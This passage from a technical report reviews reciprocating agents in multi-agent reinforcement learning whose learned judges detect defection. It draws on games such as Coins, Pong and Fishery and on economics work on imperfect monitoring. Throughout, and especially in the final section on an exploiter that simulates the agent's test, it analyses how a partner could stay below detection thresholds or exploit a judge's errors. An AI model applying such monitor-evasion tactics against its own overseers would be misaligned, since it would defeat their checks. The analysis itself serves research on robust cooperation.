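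Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, because a persistent defector otherwise exploits the agent every time it returns to cooperation. If the agent doubled α each time, the partner would lose 4.2, 8.4, 16.8 and 33.6 points for successive rounds of 21 thefts, so it would still gain from the first three rounds but not from the fourth. Raising α doesn't deter a partner that never reaches the threshold, which could easily happen in Coins. About 25 coins of the agent's colour appear in a typical game, and if the badly judged region were half the board, only 12 or 13 of them would land there. The partner could steal them all and its total would reach only about 1.3, below the threshold.

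The agent also estimates how much a partner loses when punished. It simulates a partner that responds with the learned defecting policy, so a partner that finds a better response will lose less than the simulation predicts. Lerer and Peysakhovich think the approximation is probably good enough. If it isn't, they propose training a separate partner against the punishing agent and using that partner's results instead.

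### False credit

A judge can also misjudge moves that have nothing to do with stealing. Suppose it scores a harmless sidestep at −0.05, as if the partner had given up a twentieth of a point. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, 40 sidesteps would bring the total to −2, and the partner could then steal four coins, all correctly scored, without exceeding the threshold of 2. After 200 sidesteps, it could steal twelve in a row.

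Reciprocal Q-Augmentation doesn't let the total fall below zero, so the third theft in a row would bring punishment no matter how many sidesteps came before it. Morri and colleagues identify their total as a one-sided CUSUM, a statistic from the 1950s for detecting a shift in a series of measurements.

A patient partner can still steal one coin for every 20 sidesteps under either rule, because it can make up for each theft afterwards. The floor only limits how many coins the partner can steal in quick succession.

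The floor also makes false alarms more common, because errors in the partner's favour no longer offset later errors against it. Suppose an honest partner takes an equally good alternative to the cooperative action on each of 500 steps, and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. By this report's approximate calculation, the signed total would exceed 2 at some point in a little over a third of games, and the floored total would do so in about two-thirds.

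### Searching for the judge's largest error

A low average error gives little protection against a partner that returns to the states where the judge errs in its favour. A calculation made for this report shows how large those errors could be. Suppose there are 1,000 situations in which the partner could steal a coin, each theft is truly worth 1 point, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. The judge is then right on average, and its typical error is about 0.24. But the largest underestimate among the 1,000 is expected to be about 0.97, so the judge would score that theft at about 0.03 instead of 1. With 100 situations the largest underestimate would be about 0.75. With a million it would be about 1.46, and the judge would reward the partner for stealing.

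If a partner could return at will to the theft scored at 0.03, it could repeat it about 70 times before exceeding a threshold of 2. It couldn't do that in Coins, because chance decides where the coins appear. If the 1,000 situations were equally common and 25 came up in each game, the most favourable one would appear about once in 40 games. Even a partner that knew every score could steal only three coins, one more than an accurate judge would allow. The three lowest scores among 25 thefts would be around 0.41, 0.54 and 0.62, and a fourth theft would take the total past 2. Large isolated errors matter more in games with a fixed layout, such as CleanUp-Lite, where the apples always grow in the same column and a player can keep returning to the same spot.

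The assumption of independent errors is unrealistic because a network tends to make similar errors in similar positions. The assumption exaggerates the largest error and understates how easily a partner could find and reuse it. If the 1,000 situations formed 20 equal groups, with one shared error in each, the expected largest underestimate would be only about 0.56, but it would apply to 50 situations, so the partner would run into it far more often.

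The errors may not average zero either. If a network trained on cooperative play undervalues all thefts, the partner doesn't need to search for one that the judge undervalues. There is also no particular reason for the errors to be normally distributed, and the size of the largest of 1,000 errors depends heavily on how common extreme errors are.

Rollouts are less vulnerable to this kind of search. Their sampling errors change each time the agent runs the simulation, so a partner that returns to a state where it once got a lucky score will usually get a different one. Errors from the simulated policies, however, recur across runs.

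The figure of 0.97 also depends on a search that can compare the scores. A real partner sees only its own rewards and whether the agent has begun to punish it, so it may never find the largest error.

### The theorem for consequentialist conditional cooperation

A partner has much less opportunity to search for errors when the agent judges it by the agent's own rewards. The theorem for this rule concerns average reward per step in a game that never ends. Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that, for any two policies, these averages settle at the same values wherever the game starts. This excludes games in which a single act can do permanent damage, such as wiping out the fish in a lake.

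The agent cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold. The threshold formula is the same as in play, with α again setting the leniency, except that it uses long-run average rewards against a cooperator and a defector instead of simulated totals. If the partner always cooperates, both players' averages approach the level of mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's long-run average below the threshold, the partner's own average is no higher than under mutual defection, and therefore lower than if it had cooperated.

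The penalty for defection is easy to prove. If the agent's average settles below the threshold, the agent always defects from some point on. The two defecting policies are each a best reply to the other, so the partner can't average more than mutual defection gives. The result for cooperators is slightly harder to prove, because bad luck might make the agent punish a cooperating partner. But the threshold is lower than the average under mutual cooperation, so the agent's surplus over the threshold keeps growing. Once the surplus is large enough, ordinary bad luck will almost never use it up, and the agent stays cooperative.

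Neither guarantee covers a partner that keeps the agent's average just above the threshold. Suppose the agent averages 1 point a step under mutual cooperation and −1 when exploited. With α at 0.05, the threshold is 0.9. If the agent's average falls in proportion to the time the partner spends defecting, the partner can defect almost 5% of the time forever without punishment. So α is roughly the share of time a partner can defect unpunished, though this is this report's own interpretation.

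If errors in the learned policies make the agent's simulations estimate the cooperative average at 0.96 instead of 1, the threshold drops to 0.862, and a partner can take about 38 points more from the agent over 1,000 steps than the designer intended. That loss is substantial, but the partner can't make the error bigger. In the long run, a partner that holds the agent below the lowered threshold still gets no more than it would from mutual defection. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has no comparable limit once its debits are learned.

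The weakness of the result is that it may take a long time to apply, and a finite game may end before then. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that detection is slower when rewards are more random and when the game takes longer to settle into its average behaviour. In their modified game of Pong, when one player scores, the other loses 2/p points with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. With p at 0.1, the agent loses 2 points on average each time its partner scores. But if the partner scores ten times, there is still about a 35% chance that the agent has lost nothing, in which case a judge that uses only rewards would have no evidence against the partner.

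The theorem also depends on the partner caring about its own reward. If the partner eventually learns its best response, the agent's long-run average reward is guaranteed to be at least what it would get under mutual defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer claim no general guarantee against a partner that sets out to destroy value, and such a partner may be able to push the agent's reward well below that level.

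### Deviations that leave no trace

Economists worked on a similar problem well before learned judges existed. In a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, players see only signals of each other's actions, and those signals depend partly on chance. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied an employer who sees whether a worker succeeds in each period but not how hard the worker tried. In Radner's solution, the employer pays a fixed wage for a long review period and then counts the successes. If the count is more than a set margin below the average that full effort would produce, the employer switches for a while to a less generous arrangement that is worse for both of them.

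The margin has to allow for bad luck without allowing much idleness. In a review of R periods, the effect of luck on the count grows roughly with the square root of R. Radner makes the margin grow faster than that, but more slowly than R itself. If the margin is R to the power 0.6, for example, it is about 251 successes over 10,000 periods, while the standard deviation due to luck is at most 50. Over a million periods, the margin is about 3,981 and the standard deviation is at most 500. As reviews get longer, honest workers become less likely to fail the review, while the tolerated shortfall drops from 2.5% of the periods to 0.4%. Radner shows that if both sides are patient enough, such reviews can bring them as close as they like to an efficient arrangement.

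Longer reviews do not help in the same way against the fixed errors of a frozen network. If a partner can keep using moves that the judge undervalues by 0.02 points each, the hidden gain grows in proportion to the number of moves and reaches 20,000 points after a million. A tighter margin wouldn't reveal this gain, because the judge's total doesn't include it.

Radner's worker can also build up credit. A worker who meets the quota early has no reason to make an effort for the rest of the review, and can "coast". Such a worker is like the partner with a negative total debit, except that the worker's successes were real. To discourage coasting, Radner suggests paying the worker a share of any successes beyond the quota. Keeping the tally secret might also help, but Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, found that private performance signals bring only small gains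 in efficiency over public ones when signals meet a condition for telling different players' deviations apart.

Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, found that adding up evidence and comparing the total with a threshold can achieve nearly everything that more complicated rules can in a version of Radner's game without discounting. The method is not inherently weak, but its success depends on whether cheating affects the evidence.

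Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, gave conditions under which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that leave each of them at least as well off as the worst the others could force on them. The central condition is that the game can be played in ways where no deviation by one player produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by another, so that the players can tell whom to punish. In a two-player game, a reciprocating agent knows whom to blame for a defection but still has to detect it. The paper uses a separate condition to ensure that a single player's different actions can be told apart, according to a blog summary, *Folk theorems by FLM (1994)* (2005).

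If a deviation doesn't change the distribution of signals, it doesn't change how the other player responds to them, so the deviator is as likely to be punished as if it had cooperated. No punishment can deter a profitable deviation of this kind, however severe the punishment or patient the players.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a more general limit, which applies to every equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring:

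gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ]

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals, and all three quantities are averages over equilibrium play. If detectability is zero, no equilibrium can include behaviour from which a player would profit by deviating. When it is merely small, patience can compensate, but only up to a point. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player's move produces a signal that is correct with some fixed probability. If the signals are right 51% of the time and the discount factor is 0.98, their inequality implies that a player can cooperate in at most about 18% of rounds, weighting later rounds less. (The 18% figure is the report's own calculation from their formula.)

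Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound is for games that repeat the same one-shot interaction, so it doesn't transfer directly to a game like Coins, where each move changes the position. The simpler argument about unchanged signals does transfer, if one treats the judge's score as the signal. An agent playing approximate Markov tit-for-tat can see its partner take the coin, but it decides whether to punish based only on the score. If the judge gives the theft the same score as a cooperative move, the theft doesn't affect that decision. In the economists' models, the game determines which deviations are undetectable, and a designer who knows the signal probabilities can identify them. With a learned judge, which deviations are undetectable also depends on the network's errors, which can differ from one state to the next.

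*Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) gives conditions under which patient players can sustain cooperation even when they are unsure how signals relate to actions. The signals must carry enough information to resolve that uncertainty. A frozen agent of the kind Lerer and Peysakhovich describe has no way to revise its judge during play, so it will keep giving the same theft the same low score even if its falling rewards show that something is wrong.

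## Experiments with partners that do not adapt to the judge

If a judge undervalues a theft, the agent loses nothing unless a partner commits that theft. Researchers first tested learned judges in 2017 and 2018, mostly with partners that followed a fixed policy: a cooperator, a defector or a mixture of the two. Such a partner behaves the same way whether or not the agent punishes it, so it can exploit a judge's error only by accident.

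### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat in Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich summed up each strategy's performance with three measures, all in points per game:

- *Self-match* is the agent's score when it plays a copy of itself.
- *Safety* is the agent's score against a defector, minus what a defector scores against another defector. A negative figure means that the agent would have done better to defect as well.
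- *Incentive* is the partner's score when it cooperates with the agent, minus its score when it defects. A positive figure means that cooperation pays.

Each pairing of strategies played 1,000 games. In Coins, an agent that always cooperated scored 68 for self-match, −58 for safety and −41 for incentive, so a partner gained 41 points by defecting against it. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat scored 63, −16 and 33 on the same measures, so a partner that defected against it lost 33 points.

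The scores also give a rough idea of how much the defectors stole. Against an unconditional cooperator, a defector earned 68 + 41 = 109 points, which suggests that it took about 41 of the cooperator's 68 coins. The cooperator would then have collected 27 coins and lost 82 points to theft, for a total of −55. That is close to the −58 it must have scored if two defectors average zero. (These games evidently had many more coins than the 50 or so in the earlier examples, so the totals aren't comparable.)

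On the same assumption, approximate Markov tit-for-tat scored −16 against a defector. If a cooperator earns about 63 points with this agent, as a copy of the agent does, the defector earned about 30, much less than it would have earned by cooperating but more than the zero it would have earned with another defector. A persistent defector can steal again after each punishment, so some of the agent's losses must be rule slack. We can't tell from the scores whether the judge also undervalued some of the thefts.

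The self-match score is some evidence that the judge also mistakes cooperation for defection. Two copies of the agent should follow the cooperative policy throughout and score 68, like two unconditional cooperators. They scored 63, and the 5-point shortfall probably comes from punishments that neither copy deserved.

Lerer and Peysakhovich's other test used a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2. Their published figures for this game conflict. The summary gives approximate Markov tit-for-tat a safety score of −1 and an incentive score of 2.5, while the full matrix of results implies −4 and 0. An incentive score of 0 would mean the partner had no reason to cooperate. When Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the strategies again, using the same 18 pairs of trained players, they got a safety score of −5.2, which is closer to the matrix,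 and an incentive score of 2.6, which is closer to the summary.

### Fishery, Pong and luck

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested consequentialist conditional cooperation, a rule that judges a partner by the agent's own rewards, in the game Fishery. They trained 50 pairs of players with selfish and with shared rewards, then ran 22 matchups between agents using the rule and fixed cooperators or defectors. The agents quickly limited their losses to defectors and kept cooperating with cooperators.

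Peysakhovich and Lerer also held a tournament of 1,000-step games between players drawn at random from the trained pool. The agent again did well with copies of itself, was hard for defectors to exploit, and gave its partners a reason to cooperate. No player met an opponent it had trained with, so the agent's success didn't depend on knowing a particular partner. But all the opponents had learned through the same kind of self-play. The selfish ones tried to catch every fish, which soon pulled the agent's total below its threshold. A partner that took a young fish only now and then could have kept the agent's total just above the threshold, but the tournament had no such partner.

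The rule also worked in ordinary Pong and in Coins on a larger 8×8 board. It failed in the risky version of Pong, where a player who conceded a point had a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing. The table gives Peysakhovich and Lerer's scores for both versions of Pong.

| Strategy | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive | Risky Pong: self-match | Risky Pong: safety | Risky Pong: incentive |
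|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the two reciprocating agents did about equally well. In the risky version, a partner gained 5.7 points by defecting against consequentialist conditional cooperation but still lost 2.5 points by defecting against approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

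Small differences in the risky game may be due to chance. The safety score of "always cooperate" and the incentive score of "always defect" both measure how much a player loses by cooperating with a defector. They agree exactly in ordinary Pong but differ by a point in the risky game. The failure of consequentialist conditional cooperation is too large to be due to chance.

This happens because the agent's own rewards may give no sign of defection for a long time. After the defector's first five points, the agent has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of having lost nothing, a 33% chance of having lost 20 points, and an 8% chance of having lost 40 or more.

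A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that this accounts for most of the exploitation. Against an unconditional cooperator, a defector scored about 12 points in a 1,000-step game. Suppose the reciprocating agent cooperates until its first 20-point loss and then defects until the end, because it is unlikely to earn back so much. On average, the defector would score about 7 of its 12 points before the agent reacted. In 28% of games, the agent would never react. If both players earn points at the usual rate for mutual defection once the agent starts defecting, the agent's safety score would be about −11 and its incentive score about −5, compared with measured scores of −12.2 and −5.7.

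This calculation assumes that the agent's networks set the threshold correctly, so the exploitation comes from slack in the rule rather than an error by the networks, although the designers didn't choose to allow it. More accurate networks would not help the agent, but a longer game would. In a game ten times as long, the defector would still score only about 10 points on average before the agent's first loss, compared with the roughly 120 it could score against an unconditional cooperator.

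Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoids the problem because it estimates what the partner would gain from an action, and scoring still earns the partner exactly 1 point. This method may also have lowered its self-match score, which fell from −1.6 to −3.6, closer to mutual defection than to full cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that rollouts need large batches in the risky game. With smaller batches, a few 20-point losses in the simulations could make an innocent action look profitable. Some of the drop may also be due to chance.

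### The cooperation-degree network

Wang and colleagues got their nearly linear results by testing blended partners at intervals of 0.1 on the cooperation scale. They took each reading after the average had settled, which is easier than judging a partner from a few moments of play.

These results are less impressive than they may seem, because a blended partner only mixes the moves of the two training policies. If the defecting policy in Gathering fires its beam on 30% of steps and the cooperative policy never fires, a partner of degree 0.7 would fire on roughly 9% of steps, and a partner of degree 0.4 on roughly 18%. Counting shots would also produce a nearly straight line.

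Wang and colleagues also had two agents with this judge play each other. The pair reached full cooperation from every combination of starting policies, even when both began by defecting. This took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear but longer in Gathering. The researchers attribute the difference to nearby fruit in Apple-Pear, which can make even a defector look cooperative and so leads the other agent to cooperate more.

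That helps when both agents reciprocate, but it could also help a selfish partner. Collecting one's own fruit harms nobody, so a high score for it would be a blind spot only if the score stayed high when the partner went on to take the agent's fruit as well. In Apple-Pear, the network's input covers all the states visited so far, so it still includes the harmless early moves when the partner takes the second fruit. None of the test partners had learned to take advantage of this.

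The partner that came closest to being devious in these tests switched between the cooperative and defecting policies on a fixed schedule, without the agent knowing when. The interval between switches ranged from 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and from 100 to 500 in Gathering, though the paper's text gives the Gathering intervals in episodes and its captions give them in steps. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected.

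Detection was less accurate when the partner switched quickly. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent needs several episodes to detect a change, and the partner may have changed again by then.

If the Gathering intervals are in steps, the delay could make the agent slightly more generous while its partner is defecting than while it is cooperating. In that game the network takes the last 50 states as input, and the agent moves 2% of the way towards each new estimate. If the network's output is the share of those 50 states in which the partner was following the cooperative policy, and we ignore the agent's small bonus for generosity, then with a partner that switches every 100 steps the agent's degree of cooperation averages about 0.55 while the partner is defecting and 0.45 while it is cooperating. If the partner switches every 300 steps, the average during defections falls to about 0.25.

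This calculation uses a network that reads every state correctly, so the weakness is again rule slack. It is less clear whether a partner could benefit from this weakness. Wang and colleagues compare the agent's reward and the joint reward with those from simpler strategies, but neither comparison shows whether the partner received more reward by switching than it would have by cooperating throughout.

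### How a fixed defector can miss a blind spot

In all of these tests, the defectors came from the same kind of training as the judge. Wang and colleagues' partner switched between the two policies that had supplied the network's training examples. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's tournaments, the defectors had learned from the same selfish reward as the policy that the agent simulates to set its threshold. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent itself punishes with a selfishly trained policy of this sort. The tests therefore measure how well an agent handles the kind of defection its designers had already produced.

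Failing such a test still shows that an agent can be exploited. In risky Pong, the defectors made a profit without any knowledge of the judge, so a partner that learned from experience could do at least as well by copying them. Passing is weaker evidence, because a fixed defector may run into one of the judge's blind spots without exploiting it much.

Suppose the judge in Coins correctly scores a theft as 1 point in 90% of positions but as only 0.1 in the rest. A defector that steals coins wherever they appear would be debited 0.91 points per theft on average, so it could steal only about 10% more than under an accurate judge before the agent punished it. The agent's safety score would hardly change. A partner that stole only in the misjudged positions could take about ten times as many coins before punishment, if enough of them appeared there.

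## Experiments with partners that learn against the judge or simulate it

A partner that learns by trial and error will repeat a defection that goes unpunished, so it can exploit errors in the judge that a fixed defector would benefit from only by chance. Several groups have trained selfish learners alongside reciprocating agents, and many of those learners ended up cooperating. One group also built a partner that simulates the agent's test for defection and defects when it expects to pass. Over 4,000 steps, this partner seems to have hurt the agent, though it is less clear that the partner itself gained.

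### A learner against approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a selfish learner in Coins against a teacher, a player with a fixed strategy. When the teacher always cooperated, the learner ended up taking every coin. It did the same when the teacher always defected, but more slowly, because a trained defector grabs coins so fast that a beginner gets few rewards to learn from. When the teacher played approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the learner started to cooperate, and both players earned more than they did with the defecting teacher.

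The always-cooperating teacher is a control, which shows that the learner could discover theft when stealing raised its score. The tournament scores explain why the learner gave up stealing from the reciprocating agent. A partner that always cooperated with that agent earned 65 points a game, while one that always stole earned 32. To beat 65, the learner would have had to steal selectively.

This experiment gave the learner little chance to exploit the judge. The judge calculated its debits with rollouts instead of a learned Q-function, so there were no Q-function errors for the learner to find. In Coins, the rollouts should also be close to exact. After a theft the coin is gone and the players stand on ordinary squares, so the simulated policies continue from a kind of position that was common in their training.

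The learner may also have been unable to use the slack in the threshold. The network that Lerer and Peysakhovich describe for Coins takes only the current board as input, so a learner with that network could not count its own thefts or tell whether the agent was punishing it. It could learn to steal from some positions and not others, but not to stop when the total was just below the threshold. If it kept stealing at any steady rate, it would eventually trigger a punishment.

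Lerer and Peysakhovich tried the same experiment in their version of Pong and could not get it to work. The threat of punishment matters only to a learner that gives future points nearly full weight, and their training algorithm was unstable when future points were weighted that heavily.

They also had their Coins agent judge defections with a learned Q-function. They gave the Q-function extra training on off-path states by having one player follow a mixture of the cooperative policy, the defecting policy and random moves while the other kept cooperating. They found this judge less efficient than rollouts and do not report training a selfish learner against it, which would have been a much more direct test for blind spots.

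### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation against an ordinary learner

Morri and colleagues tested a learned Q-function against a partner that kept learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They chose PPO because pairs of PPO learners had earned the lowest joint rewards in their earlier experiments, which made it the hardest partner to steer towards cooperation.

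They first paired PPO with an agent that always cooperated, then with both versions of the agent that switches between cooperation and punishment, one frozen and one that learns during play.

The three small games were repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma used the payoffs from the example at the start of this report. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 points each, but if one player forages while the other hunts, the forager gets 3 and the hunter loses 1. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a whole number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.

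The table gives average rewards per round at the end of training.

| Game | Highest possible joint reward | Two PPO learners, jointly | Always-cooperating agent / PPO | Frozen switching agent and PPO, jointly | Learning switching agent and PPO, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 0.7 / 3.7 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 2.9 / 3.8 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 4.9 / 8.5 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

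In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PPO took advantage of the agent that never punished. The two scores are about what they would be if PPO had defected in three-quarters of rounds. Against the switching agent, PPO almost never defected. Morri and colleagues don't split the joint reward between the players, but in this game the total is enough to rule out much exploitation. A round in which only one player defects yields 4 points instead of 6, so an average of 5.99 allows at most one such round in 200. PPO can't have gained more than about 0.005 points a round from such rounds.

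The Stag Hunt is a weaker test of exploitation, because a player whose partner hunts scores highest by also hunting. PPO's 3.8 points with the always-cooperating agent would fit foraging in a fifth of rounds. That would have lowered PPO's score by 0.2 points a round and the agent's by about 1 point, so PPO was hurting the agent without gaining from it.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player can cheat more subtly by naming 9 against a partner's 10, which earns the player 11 points and leaves the partner with 7. Morri and colleagues count any number above 8 as cooperation, so this undercutting qualifies as cooperative. But the agent's judge relies on Q-values rather than that definition, and an accurate Q-function would record a loss of 3 points each time.

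PPO and the frozen agent averaged 19.3 points together, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Full cooperation yields 20 points, and a round of 9 against 10 yields 18. Some results must have fallen below 18, because results that all lie between 18 and 20 can't have a standard deviation above 1. Undercutting by 1 in about a third of rounds would therefore explain the average but not the standard deviation. Without separate scores for the two players, we can't tell whether PPO profited.

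PPO may also have searched poorly. Against the always-cooperating agent in this game, it earned 8.5 points a round, and the scores suggest that it usually named 6 or 7. If the agent always named 10, which is uncertain, PPO could have earned 10 points by matching it or 11 by naming 9. PPO would then have missed the best way to exploit a partner that never punishes, and its failure to cheat a partner that does punish would be weak evidence that cheating was impossible.

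### Why small games leave little room for blind spots

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a judge has very little to learn. If the state is just the last pair of moves, there are only four states, and in each one the judge has to compare two possible moves by the partner. Ordinary exploration during training covers all four many times, so a partner can't lead the agent into a state it hasn't seen.

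The size of the harm also helps. When a partner defects on a cooperating agent, the agent's reward for that round drops from 3 to 0, so the Q-function can detect the defection from the immediate reward. If the judge's errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 thefts, the largest underestimate across four situations is expected to be about 0.31 points, and the defection would still score about 2.7. Across the 1,000 thefts, the largest expected underestimate was 0.97, nearly the full value of a stolen coin.

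Even on a 5×5 board, Coins has nearly 2,000 arrangements in which the partner stands next to one of the agent's coins. The Traveler's Dilemma, with 81 possible pairs of moves, falls between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. So the frozen agent's success in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that its threshold and punishments work when the judge is nearly right, but not how often a learned Q-function would be wrong in a larger game or whether PPO would find the errors.

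In CleanUp-Lite, a larger game, Morri and colleagues tested only the switching agent that was still learning. It punished by zapping, and over all of training it attempted about 60,000 zaps and landed 12,000, compared with 11,000 attempts and 3,300 hits when cooperative agents played copies of themselves. The next table covers the last ten episodes of training, with the spread over five runs.

| Pairing | Apples collected by PPO | Dirt cleaned by PPO | Joint reward |
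|---|---|---|---|
| Two PPO learners | 40 ± 40 | 160 ± 40 | 14 ± 5 |
| Always-cooperating agent and PPO | 100 ± 60 | 160 ± 90 | 18 ± 5 |
| Switching agent and PPO | 80 ± 29 | 189 ± 22 | 16 ± 2 |

PPO cleaned a little more and ate a little less when the agent could punish it, as one would hope, but the differences are smaller than the spreads. Joint reward was highest with the agent that never punished. Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment may have limited benefit in a game where coordination matters more than exploitation. The totals don't show whether the extra zaps were responses to real defections or to false alarms.

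### Judges that keep learning

In several other experiments, the judge kept learning while the partner learned. Eccles and colleagues trained a selfish learner with agents whose judge was a niceness network, then repeated the experiment with agents that used a hand-written score. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much worse a learned judge works than a hand-written score.

In Coins, both kinds of agent did better than pairs of selfish learners, but neither matched the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. The hand-written score counts every stolen coin correctly, so misjudged thefts can't explain why agents using it fell short. Eccles and colleagues think the agents' responses were less clear than a switch between two distinct policies, and so taught the partner less effectively.

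The other games had five players, one selfish learner and four reciprocating agents. In Cleanup, the learned judge led to nearly the same final performance as the hand-written score. In Harvest, where apples regrow faster near other apples and a stripped patch never recovers, the hand-written score led to higher joint rewards, and sooner. Eccles and colleagues point out that agents with a ready-made definition of cooperation have much less to learn.

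They also measured how strongly players in Cleanup influenced one another, by training a separate network to predict everyone's actions and examining the strength of its internal connections between players. The selfish learner's influence on the agents was 0.97 with the hand-written score and 0.35 with the learned judge. Selfish learners' influence on one another was 0.27. By this measure, agents trained with the learned judge responded much less to their partner's actions than those trained with the hand-written score, even though the partner still learned to help clean the river.

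The partner cooperated because of how the reciprocating agents responded to it. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of it together without any reciprocating agents and continued training, the copies soon cleaned less and their joint reward fell. The partner would therefore presumably have exploited a large gap in the agents' responses if it had found one.

A judge that keeps learning may close such a gap by itself. If the partner discovers an undervalued theft and repeats it, each repetition gives the network another example of how the theft affects the agent's reward, whereas a frozen network can't learn from these examples. But continued training also leads a niceness network to treat a partner's habitual harm as normal, so it can hide one kind of defection while exposing another.

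Zhou and colleagues trained their Reciprocators in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, again with both sides learning. They report that the agents steered ordinary selfish learners towards cooperation and resisted exploitation by more sophisticated learners, which account for how the other player will learn. One such method, model-free opponent shaping, treats a whole training run as a single long game and replays it many times to find out how to steer the opponent. Zhou and colleagues object that a real opponent would not let itself be repeatedly reset to its starting point. That objection does not apply to a frozen agent, which is the same at the start of every game.

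Foolproof Cooperative Learning, which Jacq, Perolat and colleagues published in 2020, sought cooperative strategies that a selfish partner can't profitably exploit. As Morri and colleagues describe it, the agents can communicate freely, see each other's actions and rewards, and judge cooperation with a jointly obtained Q-function. Against a standard learner, the method mostly prevented exploitation, but it induced cooperation only when several copies of the agent played in the same game.

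### How learning tit-for-tat tests its partner

Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, designed a reciprocating agent for a situation in which both players are still learning the game. Even a well-meaning partner makes bad moves at that stage, so a single bad move proves little. Their agent, learning tit-for-tat, asks instead whether the partner's recent moves look like those of somebody learning to cooperate. Its judge is a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a simple explanation of some data fits about as well as a more flexible one. The test works as follows:

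1. The agent trains a network on the sum of both players' rewards, to estimate what a cooperative partner would have learned by now. It converts the network's values into probabilities for each move. A setting called the temperature determines how often the partner would try an inferior move, and the agent picks whichever candidate temperature best fits the partner's play.
2. It trains a second network to predict the partner's moves from the state of the game, without assuming that the partner is cooperative.
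3. For each recent move, it records the logarithm of the probability that each of the two models gave to that move.
4. At the end of each 20-step episode, it draws many random samples from these records. For each sample, it subtracts the flexible model's average from the cooperative model's average. A negative result means that the flexible model fits better.
5. It puts the results in order and reads off the value at a chosen cutoff, q. If q is 0.95, for example, this is the value that 95% of the results fall below. It averages this value with those from previous tests, and if the average is below zero, it punishes the partner for one episode.

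A high cutoff makes the agent lenient, because the agent punishes only when nearly every sample counts against the partner. When it punishes, it announces that it is doing so and follows a policy trained to minimise the partner's reward.

This invented example uses the sample sizes from Clifton and Riché's earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which the agent drew 50 samples of 20 moves from the partner's last 200. Suppose a cooperative learner would defect by accident on 5% of moves, but this partner has defected on 50 of the last 200, or 25%, and the flexible model has learned that rate exactly. Each cooperative move then counts 0.24 in the partner's favour, since ln(0.95/0.75) ≈ 0.24, and each defection counts 1.61 against it, since ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ −1.61.

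An average sample contains five defections and gives a result of about −0.23. But some samples contain fewer by chance, and the one at the 95% mark has only two, which gives about +0.05. An agent with a cutoff of 0.95 would therefore not punish this partner, but one with a cutoff of 0.55 or 0.75 would. Both models in the example are exactly right, so the tolerated defections are rule slack.

Like Wang and colleagues' classifier, the test measures how cooperative the play seems, not gain or harm. This caused trouble in Coins, where several routes to a coin are often equally short. In the draft, an agent could treat a partner as a defector just for taking a different route from the one its model favored. Clifton and Riché discouraged their networks from becoming too confident about any one route, and report that getting the desired results took a fair amount of tuning.

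In the later version, the test treats moves as equally good if their estimated values are within 0.25 of one another. A theft in Coins lowers the two players' combined reward by far more than that, so the test would still detect it if the network were accurate. But if the network's error brought the estimated value of a theft to within 0.25 of the best move's, the test would score the theft as fully cooperative.

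Clifton and Riché also paired the agent with an ordinary selfish learner that had no information about the test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both ended up defecting. In the draft's Coins experiment, the selfish learner earned less than it would have with another selfish learner, and the agent also did very badly. The learner did not exploit the test, but it also never learned that cooperating would have stopped the punishment.

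### An exploiter that simulates the test

Clifton and Riché then built a partner to get around the test. This exploiter trains one network to cooperate and another to maximise its own reward. It also keeps its own versions of the agent's two models and applies them to its own behaviour, so it can run the test on itself. It cooperates if it predicts that a test with cutoff q would detect a defection, and otherwise makes the selfish move. It considers only the current decision and doesn't plan when its defections would be most valuable.

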